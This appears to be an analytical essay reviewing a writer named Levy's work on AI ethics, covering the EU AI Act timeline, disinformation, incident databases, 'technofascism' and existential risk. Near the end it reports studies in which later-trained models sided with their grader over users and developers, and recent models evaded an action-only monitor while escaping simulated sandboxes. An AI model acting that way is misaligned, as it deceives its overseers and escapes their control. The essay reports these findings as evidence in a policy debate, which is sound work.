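| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material, and the deadline for certain older systems to mark AI-generated content |
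| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as CV sorting |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Levy's rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI has largely become law. The duty to train staff has become weaker. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies must take measures to help their staff understand AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

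The same regulation eases a conflict between two of Levy's actions. To compare how its system treats real people from different ethnic groups, a company must know each person's group, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. Companies may now use it in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, provided that no other data would suffice and that they protect it strictly and delete it afterwards. Lippens's method avoids this problem because its applicants are fictitious.

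The rules for high-risk systems matter most for the hiring program, and the EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies that want to prepare have little official detail to work from. According to the European Parliament's note, one standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

Even in December 2027, the rules will cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply, but private employers have no such deadline. A private company that installs its program in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could sort CVs for years without meeting the high-risk duties. The GDPR and discrimination law still apply, though the European Commission considers existing law insufficient for the problems AI creates. Much of the protection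 for the 360 rejected applicants would depend on whether the company tests its program voluntarily.

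## Disinformation, extinction fears and calls for a pause

Arguments about AI concern present harms, such as a biased program rejecting a good applicant; shifts in social and political power; and existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Levy writes most about present harms, usually within companies. He has co-hosted long discussions of power but hardly mentions it in his signed articles. Only two brief remarks by him on existential risk are on record, made nearly seven years apart, and they are in some tension with each other.

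### The issues Levy set aside

In the 2024 article on trustworthy AI, Levy names four problems that go beyond any single company: disinformation, the homogenisation of thought, click work and environmental damage. He calls them central to the debate but says he cannot address them all there, which is a reasonable limit for an article written for businesses. He returns to environmental damage but says very little more about the other three.

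The Académie des technologies (2025), a French learned body, uses "mésinformation" for any false information and "désinformation" for the deliberate kind. It considers neither new, but thinks digital technology and AI have greatly increased their impact. This is partly because fakes cost less to make. A person who once needed actors and an editor to fake a news report now needs only a description of it.

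Chatbots can also repeat false information that people have made up. The presenters of The Interface, a technology podcast, posted invented information online about a hot-dog-eating championship, and chatbots reported it as true without any caveat. A chatbot that searches the web depends on the pages it finds, and on an obscure subject the false page may be the only one.

AI models may give worse help to people who already believe a falsehood. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a test in which models handled false statements well when the prompt presented them as another person's beliefs, but much worse when the user claimed to believe them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. Both models are now old, and the test did not measure how many people are misled, but it points to a weakness that a propagandist could use.

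Levy's podcast, Trench Tech, has covered disinformation far more fully than his articles have. Its producers introduced the 2024 episode with the historian David Colon by announcing an era of "total propaganda", in which Russian and Chinese authorities and American tech giants use technology as a weapon. Their reading list included work on "prebunking", which means teaching people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. In 2026, Billat returned to the subject in a column on bedbugs, deepfakes and Russian propaganda. The arguments in these programmes are Colon's and Billat's.

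Thought could become homogenised without anyone intending it. A thousand students who prepare an essay on Napoleon from different books will probably disagree about which facts matter, but if they all ask the same model, which favours likely answers, many will start from the same outline. Levy comes close to this point when he writes that the sites ChatGPT was trained on lack diversity in "schools of thought", but he treats that as a problem of bias and doesn't take it further.

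The best recent evidence is about language, so it bears on opinions only indirectly. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian commonsense test when the questions were in a regional dialect. People who speak that dialect therefore have a good reason to drop it when they want a correct answer. Developers can address this, since an Arabic model built in the Arab world outscored GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on an Arabic benchmark.

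Click work consists of small, low-paid online tasks, such as labelling pictures to train a model. In *How digital platforms use underpaid microworkers*, the sociologist Casilli describes people in France who do this work from home on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Casilli argues that technology will not abolish work but may "proletarianise" it by hiding it and cutting it into repetitive pieces.

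In *The myth of automation*, Arets interviewed Casilli in 2025 about these workers' risk of low wages, poor conditions and inadequate protection. The programme's premise was that AI will always depend on such labour. I find that less convincing than the account of present conditions, because models can already label some data and grade some answers themselves. Even so, a company could carry out all twelve of Levy's actions without asking who labelled the data or what they earned.

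### Counting incidents

Levy's main evidence that harm is growing is the AIAAIC database's count of incidents, which stops at 260 in 2021 and so doesn't cover the effects of ChatGPT and its rivals. The latest comparable figure comes from a different source, the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

The figures 260 and 362 come from different databases, so it would be a mistake to put them on the same chart. The AI Incident Database stayed below 100 a year until 2022, so the two databases' counts for 2021 differed by a factor of more than two and a half. A third count, from the OECD, reached 435 in January 2026 alone. The OECD uses software to scan news in many languages, while the AI Incident Database relies on human editors and leans towards English-language media. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported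 artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that even the totals for past years can change.

An editor's curiosity can also affect which incidents are recorded. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) summarizes 148 entries added between May and July 2026 and lists 25 under political and civic influence operations. By my count, 14 of those concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

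Each incident also counts once, whatever its size. The same batch includes a system that reportedly skipped graduates' names at an Arizona college ceremony and a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

The totals also don't account for use. Reported incidents rose by about 55% between 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT had 300 million users in early 2025, according to Orange Business, and more than 800 million in October, according to Tech.eu's "ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman" (October 2025). On those numbers, incidents per user fell, but that doesn't mean AI became safer, because most victims never make the news.

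The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images, after a sharp increase since 2022. This breakdown is more informative than the total number of incidents, and it supports Levy's concern about deepfakes better than his own figure does.

### Democracy and "technofascism"

Levy's 2024 article comes closest to discussing political power in a sentence contrasting Europe's AI law with China's use of facial recognition and social scoring. The podcast's hosts have given the subject much more time. For the live debate of November 2024, the Trench Tech team asked whether AI steadies or upsets familiar democratic, economic, geopolitical or metaphysical balances. The economist Julien Pillot joined Bertolucci and Toko as the third guest. The part on democracy lasted about 20 minutes, as long as the part on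 AI's effect on the individual.

The September 2025 episode began from a much firmer claim. Its guests, the journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, who wrote *Apocalypse Nerds*, argue that Donald Trump's second term, the tech elite's desire to accelerate change, and the power of technology form one coherent project that threatens democracy and civil liberties. Their examples include migration policy, the privatisation of core state functions, and surveillance through platforms.

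The Trench Tech producers wrote in their description that technofascism is no longer a hypothesis. The credits list Levy as one of the two hosts, but the description is promotional copy and may not reflect his considered opinion.

The hardest part of the thesis to prove is that tech companies share a coherent project. They can gain power over public life without a shared plan, because ministries and schools come to depend on their software. That weaker claim needs far less evidence, and most listeners would find it worrying enough.

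It is also the claim closest to Orange Business's interests. One line the producers highlighted from the Colon episode was that American and Chinese platforms find it difficult to refuse their countries' intelligence services access. Orange Business markets European control over data, so it gains when listeners take this seriously, though they may be right to do so.

### "Irrational fears"

According to Levy, serious questions of ethics and legal responsibility weaken people's trust in AI, and so do "irrational fears fuelled by science fiction" and by sensational media. Levy does not mention extinction, loss of control or any researcher who warns of them, so the phrase alone is not a rejection of existential risk. It could just as well refer to a fear of humanoid robots.

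Levy had addressed the subject much more directly before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence in 7 key points* (2017), a published conversation with Jean-Luc Raffaëlli, an IT architect at the French postal group La Poste, Levy noted that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had sounded the alarm. He said that humanity needed protection from major risks, including "the risk that the technology will overtake us", but without stifling creativity or competitiveness. Orange Business updated the page in July 2025 and the remark is still there, but this is only weak evidence that Levy still agrees with it.

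The two remarks are compatible, since a person can think a danger is real and that films portray it poorly. Levy may also have changed his mind, but the remarks are too short to tell.

The Trench Tech podcast adds little on this subject. Its notes for the 2025 episode on work mention a "real existential danger" that nobody discusses in meetings, but this refers to life losing its substance, not to extinction.

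Even if the idea that AI could escape human control came from science fiction, that would be a poor reason to reject the risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that a concern once confined to science fiction now shapes debates in technology and politics. They also describe the idea as highly contested. The dispute is about whether capable systems would seek power and whether people could stop them, and neither question depends on where the idea came from.

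### Which danger should come first?

The case for starting with present harms is that they are already happening and safeguards against them can be tested. When a mother pays a ransom to criminals who have cloned her daughter's voice, banks and developers can check whether a safeguard would have stopped the fraud. Nobody can test a safeguard against extinction in that way. Money and political attention are also limited, so ministers who spend time on a speculative disaster have less time for fraud or unfair hiring.

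Some critics add that talk of superintelligence distorts the debate. Ifri (2024), a French institute for international relations, argues that enthusiasm and dread about AI rest partly on narratives, including that of human extinction. La Vie des idées (2025) places the 2023 pause letter within a mythology of the "singularity", the supposedly imminent moment when machines surpass human intelligence. Companies' warnings about the terrible power of their own products also serve as advertising.

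The strongest reply is that a society cannot learn from its own extinction as it can from fraud, so waiting for extinctions to appear in an incident database means waiting too long. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026). Hubinger judged current models low-risk. Even a 1% risk would mean an expected loss of around 80 million lives.

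That sum is no more reliable than the probability in it, which is one expert's judgement. Experiments give stronger evidence. In "Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs" (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes.

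These were tests, and a model that pleases its grader is very different from one that seizes control of a country. But they concern the two things that would have to go wrong for that to happen: what models pursue and whether people notice. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in November that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control ("'Sock puppets'", Forbes Australia, November 2026).

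For most companies, putting present harms first is still right. A retailer can repair its hiring program but has almost no influence over how OpenAI trains a model. Governments and AI labs are in a different position. The AI Act's rules on CV sorting will take effect more than three years after the Act itself, so a government that waits for extinction risk to become certain may have no time left to legislate.

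### From a six-month pause to a slower pace

The non-profit Future of Life Institute published the letter in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, the signatories asked labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI development could continue. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

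In *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, Perrigo (2023) reported more than 1,000 names besides Musk's, though TIME could not verify them all. The signatories raised both present and future dangers. They asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions, and warned of losing control of civilisation.

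No leading lab paused in response to the letter. Searches of French media, Trench Tech's listings and Levy's posts for Orange Business found no reaction to it from Levy, so his view is unknown.

The request had changed by July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies used the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI helps build its successors. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out possible legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

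Amodei opposes a general pause, and the wait he proposes is at most about half as long as the one proposed in 2023. But it would recur with every large advance, and the law would enforce it, whereas the 2023 signatories relied mainly on the labs' agreement. According to Axios's "AI leaders beg" (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is fair, since a large lab can afford audits more easily than a small rival. It applies much less to the waiting period, which would most set back whichever lab was ahead.
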